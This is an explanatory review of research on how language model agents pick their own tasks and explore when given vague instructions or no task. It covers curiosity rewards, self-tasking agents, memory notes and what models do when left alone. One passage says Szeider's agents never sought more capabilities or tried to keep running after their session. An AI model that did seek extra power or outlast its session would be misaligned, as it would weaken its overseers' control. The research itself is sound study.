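# How language model agents choose their own tasks and explore, and how far the prompt decides it

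## What it means for an agent to set its own tasks

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes actions as well as writing text. It can open files, search the web or run code, and it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Most agents work on a task written by a person, such as fixing a particular bug. If nobody has specified a task, or the instruction is so loose that several quite different pieces of work would satisfy it, the agent sets its own task and pursues it.

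Two lines of research study agents that set their own tasks. Since about 1990, some machine learning researchers have tried to build systems that explore and practise without any external reward. The second line began once language models could act through tools, when researchers started leaving them alone with instructions like "Do what you want." and recording what happened. Both lines use the words "exploration", "curiosity" and "goal", often for different things, so it helps to distinguish the underlying mechanisms first.

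### From a language model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when another program, called the scaffold, runs that continuation as a command, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The scaffold also supplies the instructions and tools, stores the notes and stops the loop.

Many scaffolds follow a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out. At step t the agent has a context, which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far:

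c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The model chooses the next action based on this context. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the agent choose from A ∪ L, where A is the original set of actions and L is the set of everything one can write in language. An action from L is called a "thought". It doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It affects only the context, where it stays and can influence later steps. The agent thus loops through thought, action and observation. Yao and colleagues compare this to a cook who notices there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce instead, or who opens the fridge to find out which dishes are possible.

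In one experiment, the tools were three Wikipedia commands: one returned the first five sentences of an article, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one submitted the answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, adding thoughts to the loop raised accuracy on the HotpotQA question-answering test from 25.7% to 27.4%, but reasoning without tools scored 29.4%. The results were more impressive on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the full loop beat systems trained specially for the game by 34 percentage points.

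Researchers disagree about how much the reasoning contributed to that success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the ALFWorld performance to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the problems the model had to solve. Trivial changes to those examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected the results. This matters for open-ended work because nobody can supply a worked example of a task that does not exist yet. It is also a reason for caution when an agent's written thought seems to explain its next action.

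The system prompt and memory are two more parts of the scaffold that shape what an agent does. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before everything else the model reads. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), which describes an agent that writes its own tasks, distinguishes two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the buffer of messages from the current run (one execution from start to stop), and the scaffold empties it when the next run begins. Long-term memory is a file that the agent can write to and read again later, so only what the agent writes there carries over between runs.

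### Three choices in one folder

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built several folders of files for an agent whose only instruction is "Do what you want." One folder holds the records of a participatory budget, a scheme in which residents help decide how a city spends part of its money. It contains a README file, budgets and proposals under `data`, the rules under `procedures`, and further folders on the people involved and the schedule. The agent has seven commands, including ones to list, read and write files, run Python code, and finish.

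No new files arrive in the folder and no colleague replies, so after the first turn the agent reads only files it chose to open. Kozachek and Srivastava froze the folder because, in a working office, nobody could tell whether an agent had set its own direction or merely reacted to the latest message.

Suppose the agent lists the files in the folder and then has to choose a task. It could summarise the proposals, look for errors in the budget, write a prime-number checker unrelated to the city, or do nothing and call the finish command. The folder contains useful work that the prompt doesn't mention, including reviews that await a decision and shortfalls in fairness that only show up when someone compares two files.

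It also has to choose where to look: which files to open, in what order, and when it has seen enough. Some looking usually has to come before a sensible task, since an agent that never opens the budget cannot find an error in it. But looking can also go on with no task in view. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, define autonomous exploration in this way, as gathering information about an environment independently of any specific goal. In their formal version the agent gets a fixed number of steps to probe its surroundings and then writes a summary of what it found. (Environmental curiosity, the recognition and investigation of an unexpected but relevant observation, is a narrower matter.)

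Now suppose the agent has decided to check whether the approved proposals fit the budget. It writes a Python script, which fails because the interpreter blocks a library the script needs. The agent can retry with a slightly different script, read the figures and add them up itself, or look for another method. The task has not changed and the relevant files are already open, so the agent only has to choose whether to exploit a familiar approach or explore an untried one.

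People use "exploration" for all three of these choices, and an agent can explore a lot in one and little in another. Most of the agents that Kozachek and Srivastava left in their folders read the records but did no work on them, so they looked around plenty but chose hardly any tasks. Ye and colleagues describe a different failure, premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on habits from its training before it has found out how its current environment works. This can happen even when the task is clear.

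Some experiments separate the choices by design. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, played by people and by language models, in which the player first picks one of six potions to brew and then picks a sequence of ingredients. The game then reports success or failure. Trying twenty recipes for one potion and trying one recipe for each potion are both exploration, but the record of the game shows which one a player did. Players can see all the potions and ingredients, so they have little to inspect, and the game provides little evidence about whether a model would open the right file.

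### Two ways of training a model further

Where do an agent's habits in these choices come from? Largely, it seems, from training, and two methods recur throughout this subject.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the behaviour its developers want, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make those examples more probable. For instance, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) in which the ReAct loop had reached the right answer. The smallest fine-tuned model then outperformed a model nearly eight times its size using any of the prompting methods they tried.

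In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model does not need examples to copy.

Both methods can leave an agent poor at exploring. Ye and colleagues argue that fine-tuned agents are limited by the narrow range of their examples, while agents rewarded only for completing tasks have no explicit incentive to gather information. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly argues that developers typically optimise agents to finish in as few steps as possible, and that such agents often miss details of their environment. Their training may not have prepared them to choose a task when they are placed in a folder without one.

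### Agents that reward themselves

The older research addressed a different problem, which is that reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are rare. An agent that acts at random may never find the first one. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own software computes from what the agent has just seen or learned.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, in effect paid their agent for being wrong. A neural network predicted what would follow each action, and the reward grew with the squared error:

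intrinsic reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Here η is a scaling factor, and the "features" are a condensed description of the screen. The agent learned to cross a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* from this signal alone, without any points from the game.

An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch a television showing white noise forever, because the noise never becomes predictable. Pathak and colleagues avoided this by learning features that help to infer the agent's own actions, which leaves out changes that neither depend on the agent nor affect it. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) offers a more general solution, rewarding improvement instead of error. The agent stores its whole history and, when it finds a shorter way to encode that history, receives a reward in proportion to the bits saved. This rewards the agent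 for finding patterns that it can learn but has not yet learned. A dark room soon provides no reward because there is nothing left to learn about it, and white noise provides none because it cannot be compressed.

This idea, learning progress, also works for choosing goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define the learning progress on a goal g as the gain in the probability of success from k further episodes of practice:

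LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

Nobody can observe the future term, so in practice systems use recent progress instead. If an agent's success rate on a goal has just risen from 20% to 50%, the goal scores 0.3. A goal stuck at zero success scores nothing, and so does one the agent has already mastered. Recent progress is hard to measure over thousands of goals, and Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to do so was known. Gaven and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own success rate on each goal, so that practice on one goal also updated the estimates for similar ones. In the small text world they built to test this, the agent mastered every goal, while rival methods did so only when experts had grouped the goals for them.

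An agent that picks its own goals in this way is called "autotelic", from the Greek for self and end. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), separates such agents from those that only earn rewards for novelty or surprise. The survey treats a goal as a pair: a compact representation of what to achieve, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. The agent picks a goal, acts, scores itself with that function and learns from the score. In the simpler systems, engineers supplied both in advance, for example as target coordinates for a block on a table, so the agent could choose only among goals they had defined.

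### What language changed

A goal expressed as a sentence can describe a sequence of actions, a condition or a question to answer, while a coordinate can only specify a place. Someone who knows a few sentences can also make new ones. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) applied this to an agent called IMAGINE, which invented goals by recombining parts of goals it knew. The agent still needed a simulated companion to describe what it had done, and the goals it invented varied only slightly from those it knew.

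Pretrained language models removed much of that limit. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) put an agent in a simulated kitchen and used ChatGPT to describe what the agent had happened to achieve, propose new goals as chains of two to four things it could already do, and judge whether it had reached them. The resulting goals could be as loose as hiding an object, and no engineer had listed them. However, the kitchen was identical in every episode, which made learning much easier, and a mistaken judgment by ChatGPT could reward the agent for something it never did.

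Later designs used a language model to judge which problems were interesting. This approach relies on the assumption that models have learned from human text what people find interesting. Molinaro and colleagues point out that nobody had checked this by directly comparing the choices of models and people.

The autotelic agents in older research learn from the goals they set. A present-day agent may state a goal in plain language, such as "I will audit the budget", but usually no reward is attached to it and the model's weights stay fixed during the run. Any preference the agent has for some tasks over others has to come from its earlier training and its context.

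### When the choice falls to the agent

Outside the laboratory, people are much more likely to give an agent vague instructions than to tell it to do what it wants. Kozachek and Srivastava give "have a look at the proposals" and "see where we stand" as examples of what an office worker might type. Such instructions give an agent the same freedom they would give a colleague, but the agent lacks the colleague's knowledge of the office and accountability for the result. Kozachek and Srivastava cite a survey of British public-service professionals in which 45% reported generative AI in use in their area of work and 32% reported clear guidance on using it.

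An agent may also come to set its own tasks when it is idle. If a scaffold keeps calling the model after a job is done, or before the next one arrives, the model receives a context with no open task and must still produce output. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) deliberately created this condition by running agents in repeated cycles, with memory kept between cycles and no external task.

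An agent on a long unattended run has to choose some of its own tasks even when the original instruction was clear, because no instruction covers everything it will meet over hours of work. It may find an error outside its assignment, or finish early with most of its allotted steps unused. It then has to decide for itself what to do, and if it saves the outcome to long-term memory, its later runs start from there.

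## How an agent turns its prompt and memory into a task

In 2025, Nachkov and colleagues built an agent that writes itself a task near the start of every run and saves a summary for later runs at the end. The agent has little information beyond its system prompt, anything the user has typed and its saved notes when it picks a task, so it is fairly easy to see how each affects the choice.

The agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small, openly available model with about 4 billion parameters. It works in a ReAct loop, acts by writing code, and has tools to read, write and list files. Nachkov and colleagues ran it in the folder that held its own program, so it could find its source code if it explored the folder.

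### One run, step by step

The system prompt outlines the seven steps of each run. The user's input, if there is any, comes in at step 2 and may contain a task or a comment on how the agent should choose tasks. At step 3 the agent writes its own task between two tags so that the scaffold can extract it. The agent has instructions to propose a task if the user supplied none, and it may refine, modify or replace one that the user did supply.

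Steps 4 to 6 are the ReAct loop, which repeats until the agent has dealt with the task. In step 7, the agent stores a summary of the run in long-term memory.

A long context can confuse a model about what it should produce next, so the scaffold inserts short reminders before the key steps, such as "Now generate the task, as described previously". These help prevent formatting errors. They also mean that the agent only has to decide which task to set itself, not whether to set one.

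The system prompt encourages the agent to be curious and tells it to explore its environment, to read, summarise and understand the files there, and to write down its progress and tasks. Nachkov and colleagues call this "programmed curiosity". The instruction is only text in the context, which makes some actions more likely. Unlike the curiosity rewards of earlier research, it doesn't rely on any measure of whether the agent has learned anything, and no other part of the system measures this.

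### What the agent chose to do

The agent handled clear user requests well. When Nachkov and colleagues asked which prompt template it used, it listed the files, opened the main program and followed a reference there to the right file. It could also tell them what the user would ask next, because it found the list of queries in the code. It often failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes because it gave up early and sometimes because it didn't explore enough to connect the request to the files around it. It also failed on questions about itself. It could answer a question about "the agent" in the code, but it didn't connect that code with itself.

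When no user gave it a task, the agent solved the tasks it set itself very well, but its choice of tasks was less impressive. Over several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a temperature converter and a password generator. It also wrote one checker each for leap years, primes and palindromes, and several for perfect and square numbers. These are typical beginners' programming exercises, and none of them required the agent to open a file.

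The agent did not list or read files on its own initiative unless the system prompt encouraged it to. With that encouragement, it often got stuck rereading the same files. One plausible reason is that the instruction recommends reading but gives no signal for when more reading is no longer useful. Schmidhuber's compression reward, by contrast, would fall to zero once the agent had nothing left to learn from a file.

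Nachkov and colleagues occasionally asked the agent to favour certain tasks because they were more novel, and it adjusted its choice sensibly in the next run. But it did not save the feedback to long-term memory, so the effect soon disappeared.

Nachkov and colleagues describe one small model's behavior qualitatively, without counting how often it repeated a task or reread a file, so their observations are best read as a list of things that can go wrong. They call the agent "very sensitive" to the prompt, but they did not test this by changing only the wording, as later experiments have. The curiosity instruction also combines advice to explore with advice to write things down, so one can't tell how much each contributed.

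### What the notes need to contain

Much of the repetition came from poor notes. A finished task can influence the next choice only through what the agent wrote in its long-term memory or left in the folder.

Nachkov and colleagues saw this fail in two ways. Sometimes the agent did not record that it had done a task, and then it proposed the same task in the next run. At other times it recorded the result but not the task. If a memory file contained only the line "101: True", for example, the agent couldn't tell whether it came from a prime checker or a palindrome checker, so it would have no particular reason to avoid writing either one again.

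The agent's tasks were most varied when Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. They did not test the three parts separately, but each could help. The agent can use the stored task to avoid repeating it. The outcome shows that the work is finished; without it, a line such as "write a prime checker" might look like an item on a to-do list. The action records how the agent did the work, which could help it build on an earlier program instead of rewriting it.

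This still relies on the model to keep good notes. *PREPING* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the note-keeping into the scaffold. Its agent practises on tasks it sets itself in a new environment before any user arrives. Choi, Park and colleagues report that these tasks become redundant or infeasible when nothing controls what the agent practises, so they keep a separate memory for proposing tasks, which holds earlier tasks, the tools used, the outcomes and the reasons for any failures. Simple parsing rules extract the tools from the trajectory, so recording them does not depend on a model.

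The same memory includes a summary of which tools the agent has overused and which it has neglected. The agent can use the list of finished tasks to avoid repeating them and this summary to find something else to try. Choi and colleagues also keep rejected tasks in the record, since an agent that forgets an impossible task may well propose it again.

### Counting distinct tasks

A little probability shows how much difference a record can make. A language model normally samples its output, so the same prompt and memory can produce different tasks on different runs. One can therefore treat a task as a draw from a distribution:

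task_t ~ P(task | prompt, memory_t)

Here memory_t is whatever the notes contain at the start of run t. (Choi and colleagues use nearly the same notation for their agent, which draws each task conditional on its memory and the environment's documentation.)

Suppose first that the memory is empty or useless, so every run draws from the same distribution, and let p_i be the probability of task i. The chance that task i never comes up in n independent runs is (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that it comes up at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p_i)^n, and adding these chances over all tasks gives the expected number of distinct tasks:

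E[distinct tasks in n runs] = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

The following numbers are only an illustration, since Nachkov and colleagues did not estimate the probabilities for their agent. If there are ten possible tasks and all are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1. Ten runs then produce

10 × (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 6.5

distinct tasks on average. So even an agent with no favourites will waste about a third of its runs on repeats if it can't remember what it has done.

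Now suppose the agent has a favourite, say the prime checker, with a probability of 0.7, while the other nine tasks share the remaining 0.3 equally. The favourite is almost certain to appear, and each of the others has about a 29% chance of appearing at least once:

(1 − 0.3^10) + 9 × [1 − (1 − 0.3/9)^10] ≈ 1.0 + 2.6 = 3.6

The agent can still produce the same ten tasks, but in ten runs it produces only a little over half as many distinct tasks as the agent without a favourite. It would need 28 runs to reach the 6.5 distinct tasks that the other agent produces in ten.

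A good record changes the probabilities themselves. Say the first run produces the prime checker, the agent records it properly, and the model takes that record as a reason to choose something else. The favourite's probability drops from 0.7 to zero, and each of the other nine tasks rises from about 0.03 to 1/9. Even if the agent never records anything again, the expected total over ten runs becomes

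1 + 9 × [1 − (8/9)^9] ≈ 6.9

One useful note has nearly doubled the variety of tasks. If the agent had saved only "101: True" instead, the favourite task might well have stayed at 0.7. If it recorded every task and never repeated one, ten runs would produce all ten.

The calculation assumes that the model reads its notes and acts on them. There is some evidence from outside agent research that models do this when asked. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) gave models open questions such as "Tell me a riddle" and counted the distinct answers in ten independent attempts. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, so both repeated themselves more than the agent with a favourite in the illustration.

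Zhang and colleagues then left each model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. The answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro became roughly as varied as those from a group of eight people. Requesting novel answers in the system prompt, without showing the earlier ones, helped only slightly. If agents choose tasks the way these models answered questions, giving them a record of their past tasks should increase variety more than telling them to be original. However, all these models are now old, and none had to choose a task and carry it out.

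Qwen3-4B's small size is not a safe explanation for the repetition either. In the same experiment, smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones from the same family. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, while Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.20. Small size might still explain why the agent kept poor notes, but testing that would require running at least one larger model in the same scaffold.

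Any such count also depends on when two tasks are considered different. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as distinct if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A prime checker and a perfect-number checker are different programs, but a user with no need for the first may get little from the second. An agent can therefore avoid every task on its list and still produce near-copies.

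Memory changes the distribution only after the agent has begun to choose, but the probabilities can also be spread out beforehand. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026), one agent surveys the environment and sets a target distribution of tasks across its areas, and another agent follows that distribution when writing the tasks.

### Have models never learned to write tasks?

Nachkov and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is that the model has "likely *never been trained to generate* tasks". They add that its choices follow the statistical patterns of its training data, in which calculators and prime checkers are common, but they did not examine that data. The agent may also have chosen programming exercises because it acted by writing code and had only simple file tools, so a short program was one of the easiest things for it to make.

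The claim about training is probably wrong if taken literally. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 write task instructions, removed those that were invalid or too similar to others, and fine-tuned the same model on the rest. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to produce trillions of tokens (word fragments) of synthetic training text for Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, code and instructions. During pre-training, the model learns to predict this text, so Qwen3 practised predicting instructions as well as answers.

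A model can also write tasks without being asked for them. Chat models use special pieces of text to mark whose turn it is. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, gave Llama 3 models only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the models continued with the kind of request a user might type. Xu and colleagues collected 4 million instructions this way. In the set they analysed, more than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. This range is much wider than the one Nachkov and colleagues saw. The technique works even on models whose developers scored only the replies, not the users' requests, during fine-tuning. So a model can be capable of writing a wide variety of tasks and still return to the same few when it has to propose one as an assistant.

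The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that training as an assistant makes a model worse at the user's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to write the user's messages in real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured how often different opening messages used different words. The new model scored 94.55%, close to real users at 94.01%, while GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.42%. They also got better results by starting from a model without assistant training. But their models received a summary of what the user wanted, so the study tested how models phrase a request and gives only indirect evidence about how they choose one.

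Newer and larger models can propose useful tasks without extra training. Edy and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to invent practice tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, attempted the tasks, and the system turned the smaller model's failures into written advice. With that advice, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on AppWorld's own test tasks rose from 44.3% to 60.2%, nearly the 60.8% it reached with advice from attempts at AppWorld's training tasks. The procedure helped GPT-5.4 a lot, however, by requiring it to complete each task itself to prove the task was feasible, and by having it revise tasks that turned out to be too easy or too hard. GPT-5.4's earlier training may also have included practice at inventing tasks.

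The training explanation seems most convincing for judgement. Qwen3-4B was trained on plenty of tasks, but it may have had little or no training in judging whether a task is new, suits the folder it is in, or builds on last week's work. In their conclusion, Nachkov and colleagues similarly list balancing novelty with continuity and finding the right difficulty among the things current models are not designed to do.

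Even so, lack of practice can't fully explain the repetition. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested also repeated themselves when naming a horse or recommending a car, and models have seen many examples of both names and recommendations. Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to training that tends to associate each prompt with a single high-reward response. Training a model to propose tasks doesn't stop the repetition by itself either. *G-Zero* (2026) rewards a model for writing challenging questions, but has to penalise duplicates within each batch to keep it from repeating itself. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to add a novelty score to the reward, using a detector trained to distinguish questions already used for training from questions held back.

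## What agents do when they are given no task

The small agent that Nachkov and colleagues built kept writing calculators and prime checkers, but its instructions required it to propose a task in every run. Other researchers have dropped that requirement. They tell a model it may do as it likes, call it repeatedly, and record what it does.

### Eighteen runs with no task

*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes the repeated-cycle experiment mentioned earlier, which dates from September 2025 and used six models: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, and Grok from xAI. Each model ran three times, with ten cycles per run. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

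Within a cycle, the agent reasoned and acted in a loop much like ReAct. When the cycle ended, the scaffold started another, and the agent's notes and reflections on its own work carried over. Besides this memory, the agent had only a message channel to a human operator, who answered questions but never wrote first. The agent couldn't run code or reach the internet.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven of the 18, the agent built projects. One GPT-5 agent drew up a personal schedule with a daily time budget and a deduction of attention for each switch between tasks. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, for instance by asking whether it could predict its own next action. In the other seven it philosophised about itself. One of these agents started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is the same ship after its owners replace every plank, and decided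 that its own identity was more like "a jazz improvisation than a ship".

The pattern was strongly associated with the model. All six GPT-5 and o3 runs produced projects, and all three Opus 4.1 runs produced philosophy. The runs of Sonnet and Gemini each split between self-experiment and philosophy, and only Grok showed all three patterns, one per run.

Three runs per model is very few, so it's worth checking whether chance could have produced this. Suppose the model made no difference, and deal the 18 labels (seven, four and seven) at random to the six models, three each. The probability that a given model gets three matching labels is

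[C(7,3) + C(4,3) + C(7,3)] / C(18,3) = 74/816 ≈ 0.09

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. On average, then, about half a model out of six would be consistent across its runs. Three were: GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1. A random deal gives three or more consistent models only about 1.2% of the time. This takes the labels at face value, although Szeider derived the categories from the same 18 runs and some cases were close. Grok's project, a framework for simulating emotions, had philosophical undertones of its own.

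### How much the setup invites

Szeider's claim that the experiment had no task, no goal and no audience, and that "whatever emerges comes from the model", seems too strong. The system prompt mentions "continuous exploration" and tells the agent that it must choose what to explore. The agent has almost nothing to explore except its own memory, its own outputs and the operator, so philosophizing about itself is one of the few ways it can follow that instruction.

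The agents' limited tools have the same effect. An agent that can't run code can't find out whether a program works, and one without the internet can't look anything up. These agents had neither but could write, so even their projects were mostly plans and templates. None of them asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session, but this shows little because they had few means of trying.

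The operator's replies could also change what an agent worked on. The agent that began with the Ship of Theseus moved on to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, results in logic about what formal systems can prove, and tied them to its own nature. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent conceded that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories of consciousness. Near the end it asked about its exchange with the operator in terms of game theory, and the operator replied that it was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal". The operator may have meant only to answer politely, but finitude became the main theme of the agent's last cycles.

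Memory makes such influences last. If an agent writes about its identity in the first cycle, every later cycle starts from those notes. Ten cycles are therefore closer to one extended choice than to ten separate ones.

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that simple prompts directing a model's attention to its own processing led GPT, Claude and Gemini models to describe subjective experience. So GPT models can write this way too, although GPT-5 did not in Szeider's runs.

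Conversation alone can have a similar effect. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) let models talk freely to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Several drifted into profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract spiritual language. Anthropic, which first reported this pattern in Claude, calls it the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

The difference between models holds up despite the objection. GPT-5 built projects and Opus 4.1 philosophised, although both had the same prompt and tools. The operator can't account for all of this difference, because it was already visible in their first sessions. But the overall frequency of philosophy, seven runs out of 18, describes only these six models in this setup, and it could be very different in another environment. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten other models similar freedom in a folder of files, the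 models only read and reread the files in most runs.

### Free time with a shell and the web

If the narrow tools encouraged introspection, agents with better tools should do more of something else. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. In most of the study, models choose between two tasks, but in one part, 20 models from ten providers could do as they pleased, in 20 sessions each.

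Each session began in a new container (an isolated software environment) with no files. The agent could run commands in a terminal, search the web, open web pages, or call a "done" tool to stop early. Wang and colleagues told the agent in the prompt that it had some free time and could do whatever it liked, and they ended the session after ten turns. They also asked each model to write 20 essays on any topic, in any format and style.

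The essays were very similar. Llama 3.3 70B, which was used to label them, classified 336 of the 400 (84%) as contemplative and 19 as whimsical, the next most common tone. The most common subjects were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. The models hardly ever chose to write information or instructions, although that is what they are mostly used to produce.

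Once they had tools, the models went separate ways:

- Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, such as the Mandelbrot set (a famous fractal) or Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die.
- GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.
- Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and quit early.

This supports the objection to Szeider's setup quite well. Opus 4.1 philosophised in every run when it could only write, while a later Opus model with a terminal drew fractals. The essays show that nearly every model writes contemplative prose when simply invited to write. But GPT-5 and o3 made project plans in Szeider's experiment even though they had only writing tools, so the tools can't fully explain what the models did.

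Some of the difference between the essays and the sessions may come from the wording of the prompts rather than from the tools. Wang and colleagues describe the two prompts in one place as the same, but the versions they print differ. For the essays, they ask the model to write about anything it wants, so it only has to choose a subject. For the sessions, they offer the model free time and mention the terminal and the web.

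More capable models did more when given no task. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and compared this with their activity. The correlation was 0.65 for tool calls per session, 0.66 for turns used and 0.56 for the number of distinct topics, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Stronger models more often used all ten turns, and they favoured mathematical pictures, while weaker ones did more aimless web browsing.

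This trend could have causes other than stronger models being more inclined to explore. A model that keeps getting error messages from the terminal has less reason to continue, even if it would explore further with working commands. Most sessions that fitted none of the main categories contained substantial tool errors. Nearly all the weakest models also ran without extended reasoning, while most of the strongest had it. The number of tool calls rises about as steeply with a model's release date as with its measured intelligence, so the trend could reflect newer training for agent work. The strongest models also kept reaching the ten-turn limit, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with more turns.

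Essay length is a better measure of inclination, since writing more doesn't require skill with tools. Length rose with the intelligence index, but the correlation was only 0.43 and fell below 0.2 when Wang and colleagues replaced the index with scores from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better.

### Default subjects

Even "write about anything you want" is an instruction, and it comes in a format the model associates with being an assistant. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tried to remove both the instruction and the format. They wrote 36 openings that name no subject, in six styles, including "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and "This article presents,". Some openings were only punctuation. They tested 16 openly available models from four families. 16,000 times per model, they gave the model a random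 opening and let it continue for up to 4,096 tokens.

They also left out the chat template, which marks each speaker's turn and usually adds a system prompt. Without it, the model continues the text rather than replying to anyone.

Each model family had its own default subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6% of cases, compared with under 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Qwen's models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

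The model families also differed in the difficulty of what they wrote. Advanced or expert material, such as competition problems, made up 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming text and 27.6% of Llama's.

Kwon and Zou used GPT-OSS-120B to label the subjects, although it was also one of the models under study. To check its labels, they had two other models relabel a sample of about 33,000 texts. All three models agreed exactly on 63% of the sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as medicine and biology. The differences between model families remained in this check.

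#### What the chat template does

Kwon and Zou tested the effect of the template separately. They asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with the template and without it. With the template, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The template can also change the kind of output. When given the opening "Let's think step by step." inside a template, models often asked the user what they would like to think through.

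This fits the earlier result from *Magpie*, in which Llama 3 produced a wide range of requests when it wrote the user's turn. But the metaphor experiment used only one prompt, and Kwon and Zou present the result mainly as a plot of more widely spread answers, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The models were fine-tuned to work with the template, and without it 6.8% of the outputs at some point broke down into repeating a phrase. Agents also normally run with a template and a system prompt, so GPT-OSS writing about algorithms after the word "Actually," is weak evidence that a GPT-OSS agent would choose to work on algorithms.

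The prompt still influenced the topic when it named no subject. Conversational openings, step-by-step openings and bare punctuation mostly led to mathematics and programming. Openings in the style of "This article presents," led more often to medicine and biology, presumably because many articles that begin this way are scientific papers. The split between families was stable when Kwon and Zou divided the openings within each style in half, but a different mix of styles would have given different percentages.

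### What the defaults show about training

All three experiments found stable differences between models under the same conditions, and training is the obvious explanation. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them. Mathematics and programming were among the top five subjects for every model family, which Kwon and Zou connect with the weight developers give these fields. Model size seems to matter much less. The subject distributions of the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models had a similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical.

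But training has two stages: pre-training on text, and then the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make the model an assistant. A preference for exam questions could come from either stage. Kwon and Zou did not examine the training data, and every model on their list had been through both stages. Wang and colleagues also tested no models that had only been pre-trained, and they list this as a limitation.

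Comparing the same model before and after the second stage would help. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B with a psychology questionnaire that measures whether people see the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. The earlier version scored within the human range on good, safe and alive. The assistant version scored significantly lower on all three, while its score for enticing did not differ. So turning a model into an assistant can change its general outlook in ways its developers probably didn't intend. However, this was one model answering a questionnaire, and none of these studies made the same comparison for free choice of tasks. Kwon and Zou's procedure needs no template, so it would be fairly easy to repeat on both versions of an open model.

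Wang and colleagues call many of their models' preferences "emergent", meaning that ordinary training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, nobody rewards a model for writing about stillness instead of fixing a computer. The claim may be right, but it looks premature. Developers also train assistants to have a thoughtful manner, and an essay about silence may simply be what a model trained this way writes when it has no question to answer.

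### Preference and experience

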